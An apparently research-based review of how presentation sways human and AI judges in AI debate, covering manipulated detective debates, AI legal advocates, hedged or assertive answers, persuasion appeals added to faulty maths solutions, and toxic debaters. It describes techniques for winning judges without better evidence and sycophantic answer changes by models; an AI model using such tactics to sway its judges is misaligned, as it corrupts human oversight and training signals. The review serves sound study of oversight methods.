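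Reputation also restrains lawyers, though more subtly. A lawyer who appears before the same court repeatedly has a reason not to mislead the judges, because they will remember. The briefing review reports evidence that Supreme Court justices trust lawyers they know more than lawyers they don't. Experienced lawyers also tend to get better results, although skill could explain this just as well as trust could.

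Limits on the length of briefs prevent one side from writing more, but they don't always equalize the amount of argument. In the Supreme Court, outside groups can file briefs supporting either side. The side with more briefs tends to win, even after researchers account for the total number of words. The extra briefs may show the justices how many groups care about the outcome. Repetition also seems to help, since outside briefs that share more language with others on their side have more influence on the Court's opinion, although the justices and their former clerks complain about repetitive briefs.

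Judges can also intervene during a trial. Conley and colleagues suggest that a judge could question a hesitant witness directly, or let a lawyer ask leading questions, so that the witness's style does less damage. Judges already have the authority to do both, but the researchers didn't test whether either helps.

Finally, appellate judges usually explain their decisions in writing, which lets others check the reasoning. None of these studies compared judges who had to give reasons with judges who didn't. Writing an opinion doesn't necessarily make a judge's language more restrained, since Long and Christensen found that majority opinions contain more intensifiers when another judge dissents. A judge swayed by an advocate's manner could also write an opinion that discusses only the evidence, just as a juror could be swayed by an attorney without mentioning it during deliberations.

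## Whether style still sways judges when the other side replies

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to AI debate than mock trials do. Liu and colleagues had people judge written debates between AI systems about mysteries with known culprits. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis had AI advocates argue real appeals before AI judges. In both, the judge read a case for each side, and changing one side's advocacy still changed some verdicts.

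### Detective debates with a known culprit

Liu and colleagues took four short mysteries from a puzzle website. For each mystery, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the website's readers had found most suspicious. Each debater set out the facts, made its accusation and then rebutted the other's, for six turns in all. The judges saw only the debate, not the story.

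The researchers generated a plain version of each debate, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways. In the anchoring version, the debater kept returning to one early point as the standard for judging everything else. In the jargon version, it described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms, as a lawyer might by calling a discrepancy in a witness's timeline a "localized temporal inconsistency". In the verbose version, it added a second reason with supporting facts. In the fallacy version, it used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.

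The researchers applied each manipulation to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the rival's accuser in others, in two versions each. That made 64 manipulated debates, plus the 4 plain ones. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. The remaining 369 judged one debate each and earned a 50-cent bonus if they sided with the culprit's accuser.

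### How much the manipulations moved verdicts

To analyze the verdicts, the researchers called the first speaker A and the second speaker B. They set *X* to +1 if A used a manipulation, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did, and fitted this model:

log-odds of choosing A = α + β*X*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a judge chooses A to the chance that the judge chooses B. The constant α is A's advantage when neither side uses a manipulation, and β is the shift toward whichever side uses one. The estimates were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β. Converted to percentages, they imply that judges choose A 69.3% of the time when A uses the manipulation and 52.0% of the time when B does. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average gain to the side that uses it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p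 = 0.002).

The equation doesn't include which debater was right. A accused the culprit in two stories and the rival in the other two, so a positive β means that the manipulations helped the debaters who used them, not that they helped participants identify the culprit. The participants' accuracy doesn't reveal this effect, since the reported counts work out to 51.4% correct in the plain debates and 51.5% in the manipulated ones.

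Participants' accuracy was about chance even when both sides argued plainly, which limits what the result means. The same manipulations might matter less in debates that judges can follow to the right answer.

The raw percentages don't clearly support the model's assumption that a manipulation is equally effective for either speaker. Participants chose A 70.8% of the time in the plain debates, 66.9% when A used a manipulation and 49.7% when B did. Compared with the plain debates, only B, the second speaker, seemed to gain. But the plain group had just 72 people, so A's small drop could easily be chance.

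The researchers also estimated each manipulation separately:

| Manipulation | Shift toward the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant on its own. Only about 75 people judged each kind of manipulation, which is too few to show which kinds work or whether some work better than others.

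### Whether judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about biased argument. Of the 297 who had judged a manipulated debate, 88 correctly named the side that used the manipulation. Those 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This fits the view that people discount a style of argument once they recognize it as manipulative.

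Because the questions came after the verdict, rejecting a side may have made participants more inclined to call it biased, rather than the reverse. Participants weren't good at detecting manipulation in general, either. In the manipulated debates, 55% reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% in the plain debates, which had none. People who said they were familiar with the kind of manipulation they saw were just as likely as others to side with it.

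Noticing the bias didn't make participants more accurate. Those who correctly identified the biased side named the right culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The manipulated side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so a judge who just trusted it less would lose about as many correct verdicts as incorrect ones. To benefit from noticing, a judge has to ignore the style and weigh the evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists and closer attention to evidence, but participants who cited physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

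The judges' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Participants who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. In manipulated debates, more confident participants were slightly *more* likely to have chosen the manipulated side, although that result was borderline (p = 0.048). By contrast, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that people judging debates about science and technology were 61.3% accurate overall and 75.0% accurate on the 28% of verdicts they were surest of. A developer who kept only confident verdicts might therefore get better training data from one set of debates and worse data from another.

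### What the opponent could and couldn't answer

Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judgments even when an opponent can respond. Their debates don't fully test that claim, because they rewrote one side's turns but kept the other side's turns from the plain version. The opponent's replies rebutted the accusation but couldn't address the added jargon, fallacy or extra reason, for example by pointing out that a technical phrase added nothing or that the opponent's position had been distorted.

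The optimistic argument for debate depends on this kind of reply. In the experiment, hearing a competent case for the other side didn't cancel the effect of these manipulations. An opponent that read the manipulated text and attacked it might have reduced the 8.6-point effect, or might have wasted its limited space trying.

The way the researchers selected the debates may also have enlarged the effect. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched toward the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from manipulations that had already swayed at least one model. This is a drawback for studying how people respond to typical jargon, but it makes the setup more realistic for studying training, which also keeps what wins. A rewrite could also have passed the test by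 explaining the evidence better rather than through its style.

Some of the manipulations also changed more than style. The verbose debaters offered an extra reason and extra facts, which a judge might reasonably count in their favor. The fallacious debaters changed their reasoning, which is content. Anchoring changed which point the debater opened with and returned to. Jargon comes closest to a change of wording alone, and its estimated effect ranges from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 17.8.

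The researchers did not manipulate confident tone or incivility. They instructed the model that wrote the debates not to change how certain the claims were. Another model scored both sides on several qualities, including respectful conduct, and any debate in which either side scored below 27 out of 30 was rewritten. A sneering debater would probably have failed that check. The results show that presentation can sway judges of a two-sided debate, but not whether a confident tone or incivility would help or hurt a debater.

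Four mysteries are also a small sample. The confidence interval accounts for how much verdicts varied among participants but not for how much the effect might vary among stories, so another four mysteries could give a noticeably different figure.

### AI advocates before AI judges

Suttle and Lillis studied whether AI models could serve as legal decision-makers. They wanted a judge that listens to arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. For hard questions, they used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Because competent judges had disagreed about these cases, the researchers treated no outcome as correct, so their experiment can show that advocacy changes verdicts but not that it makes them worse.

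GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote several arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers gave a judge the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from two different advocates. They tested 20 judge configurations, many of which differed only in how much the model could reason before answering.

Their measure of persuadability starts from the fact that the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other,

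persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*.

The score for a pair of advocates is how far the more successful one's win rate is above 50%. If one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. To get a judge's overall score, the researchers added up the differences in wins for all six pairs and divided by twice the total number of trials.

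Overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time on average. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more successful advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The overall scores slightly overstate the effect because the formula counts any gap between two advocates, even one due to luck. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still score around 0.04. All of the judges scored significantly higher than chance would produce.

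These advocates didn't reply to each other either. Each wrote without seeing the opposing argument, and the judge read the two side by side, so the experiment resembles a debate with only opening statements.

### Why a judge that is hard to persuade may be guessing

A judge can get a low persuadability score either by deciding every case on its own reading of the law or by tossing a coin. Each advocate argues both sides of every case, so it wins about half the time before either judge, and both judges score near zero. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that a judge considered the case.

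Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that help to tell these judges apart. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. A judge with a firm view should give the same verdict, while a coin-tosser will change it half the time. In the other, they asked each judge to decide a case without any arguments and then showed it a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. A judge with a firm view should often stick to it. These are the results for five of the judges:

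| Judge | Average win rate of the more successful advocate | Verdicts reversed by swapping the order | Answers changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 70% | 26% | 93% |

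The first four judges look almost identical in the first column. The other two columns suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were hard to persuade because they had formed their own views, while GPT-5-nano and Magistral Small had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones. When those two heard only one side, they usually agreed with it. When they heard both, they seem to have found them about equally persuasive, so chance or irrelevant details decided the result. Qwen3-32B agreed with one-sided arguments even more often, but when it heard both sides, it chose the stronger advocate's argument more consistently.

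Being persuadable is a fault only if the wrong things persuade the judge, and a debate judge that style can't sway might be one that good arguments can't sway either. A developer who picked the judge with the lowest persuadability would have picked GPT-5-nano.

In the one-sided test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of cases when it saw only the opposing argument. That rose to 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier answer, so that the argument read like a user disagreeing with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whoever is talking to them. They think that having two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, since the judge can't agree with both. If so, some of debate's advantage over consultancy for model judges comes from reducing sycophancy rather than from one side exposing the other's errors.

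### How speaking order changes verdicts

In the detective debates, participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates (75% and 32%). Participants also chose the manipulated side more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%).

Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order because the debater accusing the culprit went first in half of the stories, but they never ran the same story in both orders. That debater always spoke first in the mysteries about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and always second in those about a briefcase and a trophy. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 66% and 72% in the first pair of stories, and 29% and 51% in the second. The first speaker may have had an advantage, or the first two mysteries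 may have been easier to solve from the debates.

In the four plain debates, the six models used for screening chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while the human participants chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. If the first speakers had clearly had better cases, the models should have favored them too. This makes it somewhat more plausible that speaking order affected the human verdicts, but the models could also have been biased toward the second speaker.

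Suttle and Lillis reran every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order reversed. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 11% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge to 58% when GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was.

Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, since models don't always give the same answer to the same question. To estimate how often, the researchers had each judge decide the cases repeatedly without arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two of its verdicts on the same case would differ at most about 6% of the time. Swapping the order changed 18% of its verdicts. GPT-5-nano gave its usual answer only 72% of the time, so up to about 40% of its verdicts could have differed without any change in order, compared with the 58% that did differ after the swap. Repeating the full debates in the same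 order would have been a better control, because two good arguments may make a judge less consistent than no arguments.

Most of the 20 judges had no consistent preference for either position. According to the reported p-values, two significantly favored the party that came first and five favored the party that came second. GPT-5-nano chose the first party 51% of the time, so a test for an overall preference would have missed that order changed most of its verdicts.

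These results don't show a general rule about which speaker benefits. The people who judged the detective debates seemed to favor the first speaker, legal judge models favored the first in some cases and the second in others, and in the earlier experiment by Carro and colleagues the second speaker usually won, helped by an extra rebuttal. Running each debate in both orders, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, keeps a consistent preference for the first or second speaker from favoring one answer, but it can't make an unstable judge reliable.

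### Legal content and rhetorical form

GPT-5.1 might have beaten GPT-4o because it found better legal points or because it wrote more persuasively. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to separate these two explanations.

First, they gave the advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case. If weaker advocates were losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap between advocates. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant.

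Next, they had an advocate argue against itself, with the summary on only one side. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each did this before four judges. The version with the summary won more often in all eight matchups, taking between 51% and 68% of trials, though only the 68% result was statistically significant on its own. The researchers calculate that eight wins out of eight would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.004), but this assumes the matchups are independent, and judges who decide the same cases with the same advocates are likely to agree to some extent. The summary helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if GPT-4o had been missing some of the good points.

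The study also compared American and Irish cases. Models tend to know more about American law than Irish law, so if legal content matters, the better advocates should have had a bigger advantage in the American cases. Persuadability was higher for the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but with only five cases per country, the difference could come from the particular cases.

The number of arguments did not consistently predict which advocate won. The advocate that made more arguments won significantly more often before five judges and significantly less often before three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments per submission, 4.3 on average, but GPT-5.1 was more successful with 3.8. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, by contrast, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion well. The legal advocates all had the same 300-word limit, and their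 judges could compare two cases instead of hearing one.

These tests are decent evidence that content matters to model judges. They provide much less evidence about style, because the researchers never changed an argument's wording while keeping its legal points the same. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that they can't say how much content and style each contributed. The gap between a strong and a weak advocate is therefore only an upper limit on what style alone might explain in these trials.

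Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair by different advocates for the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both picked GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the model judges did, although the margin was significant for only one of them. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The model judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value, such as a newer model's prose style. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance, so their rankings are too inconsistent to show that the model judges were wrong.

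### Courtesy and certainty remain untested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that makes one debater ruder or more certain, lets the other side reply, and has a separate judge decide a question with a known answer.

In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) come closest to testing whether courtesy still sways judges when the other side replies. They ran thousands of debates on controversial topics between two copies of the same model, and in most of them told one copy to be toxic, at levels from mild to heavy. The toxic debater won significantly more often than its polite opponent. The debater that spoke first also won more often, 58% to 69% of the time depending on the model and the side it argued.

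In these debates, however, the toxic debater won by getting its own target to give in, rather than by persuading a judge. The debates used the setup of an earlier study, *The High Cost of Incivility* (2025), in which a debate ends when one debater says it is "convinced" or a moderator model decides that the two agree. Models trained to be agreeable may back down when insulted, while a judge watching from outside might sympathize with the target. The topics also had no correct answers, so the wins can't show whether toxicity helped falsehood more than truth.

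Toxicity also made the debates longer. With Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, heavy toxicity raised the average from 8.3 to 20.1 arguments per debate. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, a hostile debater wouldn't have that extra time to wear its opponent down.

The nearest experiment on certainty is in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which added assertive phrasing to one of the candidate answers given to model judges. With ordinary instructions, the judges' verdicts shifted by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points. The experiment had no opposing debater to point out that the new wording added no evidence.

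## How model judges and debaters respond to confident and hostile language

Researchers have tested how language models react to certainty and rudeness in settings simpler than a full debate. These experiments measure three effects that are easy to confuse. Forceful wording can change an outside judge's verdict, make an opponent give in, or lead a model to abandon an answer it gets right on its own. A debater's reward depends on the judge, so making an opponent give in doesn't by itself win the debate. A model answering a question without an opponent is more like a judge than a debater, but it usually hears from only one side.

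### How judges treat hedges

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, started with 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. They had GPT-4o add a confident phrase to each answer, such as "very confidently", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure". Five models then judged the plain, confident and hedged versions against a reference answer. These are the shares of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted:

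| Judge | Confident | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o accepted correct answers 19 percentage points less often when they were hedged, even though the prompt included the reference answer. It also rejected wrong answers more often when they were hedged, 88.6% of the time compared with 82.1%. Hedging seems to have made GPT-4o harsher in general without changing how well it told right answers from wrong ones.

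Some hedges were stronger than "probably". One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge might read as declining to answer. Human annotators didn't read the hedges that way. In a sample of 100 questions, they correctly judged 87.3% of both plain and confident answers, and 87.0% of hedged ones.

A further test was closer to debate because judges had to choose between a right and a wrong response to the same instruction. The researchers put each kind of phrase on both sides to see which side it helped.

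| Wording | GPT-4o correct | Llama 3 8B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses plain | 93.3% | 77.0% |
| Right response hedged | 88.3% | 46.8% |
| Wrong response hedged | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Right response confident | 90.9% | 67.4% |
| Wrong response confident | 95.1% | 84.1% |

Accuracy fell when the right response contained hedges or confident phrases and rose when the wrong response did. Both kinds of phrase therefore counted against the response containing them, and hedges counted more. If debate judges reacted the same way, a debater in the invented ferry dispute would gain by dropping "probably" but not by adding "beyond any doubt".

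That would still be a problem for honest debaters, who sometimes need to say "probably" to describe their evidence accurately. Lee and colleagues had Llama 3 70B compare responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time when both models' responses were plain, but only 22.8% of the time when GPT-4o's contained hedges.

### Assertive rewriting under three judging methods

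*Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026), by contrast, found that confident wording helped. Five open models with seven to nine billion parameters judged pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of each other. The researchers had rewritten one summary in each pair to sound more assertive without changing its facts.

The study compared three ways of judging. A direct judge picked the better summary and briefly explained why. A criterion-guided judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. An evidence-first judge wrote notes on the same criteria and cited passages to support them. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could not revise, and the scores determined the verdict. The ranges below cover the five models.

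| Judging method | Shift toward the assertive summary (points) | Explanations that echoed the assertive cue | Ties between equivalent summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 to 11 | 48% to 67% | About 0% |
| Criterion-guided | 8 to 14 | 50% to 70% | 71% to 84% |
| Evidence-first | 0 to 2 | 18% to 26% | 82% to 94% |

Judges were easier to sway when they thought through the criteria, perhaps because they gave an assertive summary extra credit for qualities such as fluency. Having judges write down the evidence first almost removed the effect. But these judges also called most equivalent pairs a tie, which a debate judge who has to name a winner can't do. The ties can't fully explain the smaller effect, because judges who thought through the criteria also called many ties and still shifted the most. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences between models may be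 due to chance.

Two differences could explain why assertiveness helped here but not in the 2024 experiment. First, Lee's team inserted stock phrases, sometimes awkwardly, as in a statement that five seconds is "very confidently" the same as 5,000 milliseconds. Rewriting a whole passage can sound more natural. Second, the summaries had the same content, so the judges had little besides wording to go on, whereas Lee's judges could often work out the right response for themselves. A debate judge who can't check either side's claims is more like the judges of the summaries.

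### Appeals that add no evidence

A debater can also try to win a judge over with an appeal that has nothing to do with the question. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, took mathematics solutions that contained deliberate errors and added a sentence or two using one of seven persuasion techniques. Fourteen models scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The researchers reported detailed results for four of them on six sets of problems, making 24 comparisons for each technique:

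| Technique | Message added to the solution | Comparisons in which the score rose | Average rise in those comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | I worked hard on this, and I trust that my effort will count | 23 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | You have approved this kind of reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked this | 18 | 2.49% |
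| Flattery | Someone with your expertise will see the reasoning | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree with this solution | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | I did this under difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

These effects are small. For a solution that would otherwise score 3.5, a 3.55% rise adds about an eighth of a point. The averages also exclude all comparisons in which the technique failed or backfired, so they overstate the gain a debater should expect.

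Several appeals backfired with GPT-4o in particular. Claiming majority support lowered the scores it gave on all six sets of problems, by 2.6% to 6.5%, and claiming an expert's approval lowered them on five. Appeals to reciprocity, however, raised its scores on five of the six. Larger models weren't reliably harder to sway. The techniques raised scores more often with Llama 3.1 70B than with the 8B version, although larger judges were generally steadier in the study of hedges.

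Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen 2.5 14B compare two solutions to each of 100 problems. Without appeals, solution A won 36% of the comparisons, solution B won 41%, and the rest were ties. When only A included a claim of expert approval, A won 41% and B won 40%. Most of A's gain came from comparisons that had been ties. This fits the idea that an irrelevant appeal matters most when the judge has no clear preference, although 100 problems are too few to be sure.

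Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the appeal often became part of the judge's reasoning. Criterion-guided judges in *Faithful or Fabricated?* had a similar weakness.

Several of these appeals are false claims rather than matters of tone. For example, no mathematics expert had checked the faulty solutions. An opponent could point this out, but the experiment didn't include one, so it can't show how much of the effect would remain after a reply.

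### When only the false side is forceful

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave the judge two opposing cases on questions from TruthfulQA, which people and models often answer with common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally, a second defended a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally without admitting any doubt, and a third judged. Each side made one statement, with no replies. They tested five open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters.

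They called the share of questions on which the judge chose the false answer the persuasion override rate. They also introduced a version that counts confident mistakes more heavily:

weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts.

Confidence here is the judge's own rating, as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74.

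In an invented example, a judge gets three of ten questions wrong, so its simple error rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 when it is wrong and 0.6 when it is right, the confidence-weighted rate is 2.7 ÷ 6.9, or 39%. If those confidence levels were reversed, the weighted rate would be 22%. The measure is useful because a developer who discards low-confidence verdicts would catch very few errors in the first case and many in the second.

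For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when each side had about 90 to 120 words. Some models did worse when the statements were longer. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers lack detail and very long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

The experiment can't show that forcefulness caused the mistakes, because the false side was always the forceful one. The judges may have shared the misconceptions and might have chosen the same wrong answers if both sides had argued neutrally. So the override rate is better understood as an error rate under these conditions than as a measure of how much forceful rhetoric leads judges away from the truth.

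### Talking a model out of a correct answer

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested certainty more directly, but with a model answering questions instead of judging a debate. Ni chose 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. Without advice, its error rate on them was 0.9%. Ni then added a note recommending the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose.

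The assertive note stated the answer outright, for example "The answer is B," while the hedged version was "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure." Some notes also included a false argument, which Ni had Claude Opus 5.5 make as persuasive as possible. Assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 percentage points over hedged wording in notes without an argument, and by 27 points in notes with one.

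Authority had effects of a similar size. Attributing the note to the session organizer or a named professor, rather than to another participant, added about 10 points when the note gave no argument and about 25 when it gave one. It made little difference which authority Ni named.

The averages hide a difference that matters for debate. A debate judge usually knows the question before reading the arguments, and the debaters have no special authority. These are the error rates when the note came after the question and its options:

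| Source of the note | No argument, hedged | No argument, assertive | False argument, hedged | False argument, assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session organizer | 12.2% | 49.9% | 32.0% | 81.9% |
| Professor | 13.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Another participant | 6.6% | 17.8% | 21.0% | 26.8% |

Assertive wording raised the error rate by about 6 points when an argument came from another participant, compared with 50 when it came from the organizer. When the participant's argument came before the question, the increase was 18 points. A confident tone may therefore cause most of its errors when the model has some other reason to defer. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Ni didn't design the experiment to test this.

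Other models may react very differently. Ni cites research by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a supposedly verified source changed 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A developer choosing between these models as debate judges would have good reason to prefer Gemini, but would also need to check in the same test that Gemini changes its answer when a correction is right.

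Ni examined that trade-off with 100 questions on which Qwen3.5-27B was less consistent. In one condition, the model saw only a note from another participant. In the other, it first saw the reasoning and answer it had given earlier. The table shows how often it changed its answer to a wrong one, or corrected a wrong one:

| What the note contained | Earlier answer not shown | Earlier answer shown |
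|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only: right answers lost | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Wrong answer and false argument: right answers lost | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Right answer only: wrong answers corrected | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Right answer and true argument: wrong answers corrected | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Seeing its earlier work made the model resist bare assertions, whether they were right or wrong. But arguments, including false ones, still persuaded it fairly often. The results were similar when Ni presented the earlier work as another participant's solution, so this resistance doesn't seem to depend on the model recognizing the answer as its own.

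Suttle and Lillis found roughly the opposite with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because models disagree more readily with another participant than with a user. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether this is the reason.

### Whether 2026 judges resist tone and authority better

Most of the judges described so far are from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two models from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

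Each judge compared pairs of answers before and after the researchers added an irrelevant cue. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers also repeated the original prompts and subtracted the changes that occurred without a cue.

The newer judges were much better at ignoring the order of the answers. When the answers swapped places, the two 2024 judges changed 37% and 21% of their verdicts beyond chance, while none of the 2026 judges changed more than 6%. But the newer judges' reactions to emotional tone and authority were no weaker than those of the older judges.

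For the tone test, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote one of the two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. An angry answer to a simple arithmetic problem began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Both original answers reached the right result, but one explained it more clearly. A typical typed decision model preferred the clearer answer 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time when that answer had an emotional tone.

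The report gives less detail about how tone affects judges that write text. Their accuracy, averaged over tests of emotional tone and padding, fell by 12 to 17 percentage points for the 2026 models, 12 for GPT-4o and 5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was less accurate to begin with. Newer judges therefore had no clear overall advantage on these tests, but the average doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of padding.

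The rewrites may also have changed more than tone. A sad or angry explanation can be harder to follow, and the difference between the original answers was their clarity. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, possibly because certain rewrites made the answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human ratings of the same answers could show whether they did.

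To test appeals to authority, the researchers attached invented books, web addresses or quotations to one of the answers. The typed decision models were generally less likely to choose an answer when it had the citation. Their median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 41% when the better answer did. Citations on the better answer also affected the 2026 judges that write text.

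Distrusting these citations may have been reasonable, since one attributed to Nelson Mandela the statement that the last step in a bird's development is leaving the nest. A judge who doubts an answer after reading that isn't necessarily biased against authority. Still, the experiment shows that judges may respond to authority with suspicion instead of deference, which fits GPT-4o's reaction to supposed expert approval in the mathematics study.

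On this evidence, newer judges don't seem to resist authority and emotional tone better than older ones, but the sample was two older judges and five newer ones, and it left out larger models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The results don't support the pessimistic view of debate either, since both cues often hurt the side that used them. They aren't a clean test of incivility, though, because the researchers pooled the four emotions and the angry answers were rude to the reader instead of an opponent.

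A cue can also shift a model's probability without changing its verdict. In tests of tone, authority, order and claimed popularity, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. A developer who counted only reversed verdicts would miss these shifts, but they would still affect training if the developer used the probability as a debater's reward.

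### Why toxic debaters beat their opponents

The clearest evidence that hostility helps debaters win comes from Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, who ran debates between copies of the same model. A debater won by persuading its opponent, and there was no outside judge or correct answer.

*The High Cost of Incivility* defines the three levels of toxicity used in these debates. Mildly toxic debaters were sarcastic, smug and passive-aggressive. Moderately toxic ones were condescending and rude, and dismissed arguments as idiotic. Heavily toxic ones insulted their opponents and were openly cruel. These are the shares of debates that the toxic side won:

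| Model | Toxic debater argued for the motion | Toxic debater argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63.8% | 61.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74.2% | 75.3% |

Toxicity helped on both sides of the motion, and it helped most with the smallest model. Size may not be the reason, because there were only three models, all from different developers.

The debates end when one side gives in, so the toxic debaters may have won by refusing to, without being especially persuasive. A model playing a contemptuous character is unlikely to say that its opponent has convinced it, whereas the polite copy has no such character to maintain. The earlier study also describes polite debaters restating their points, clearing up misunderstandings and trying to calm things down. Testing a polite but stubborn debater could show how much of the advantage comes from hostility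 itself.

There is also an apparent contradiction in the results. The paper suggests that more extreme toxicity may be counterproductive, because moderate and heavy toxicity came with lower win rates for GPT-OSS. It bases this on the following figures:

| Toxicity level | Side for the motion won | Side against the motion won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Mild | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| Moderate | 45.2% | 54.8% |
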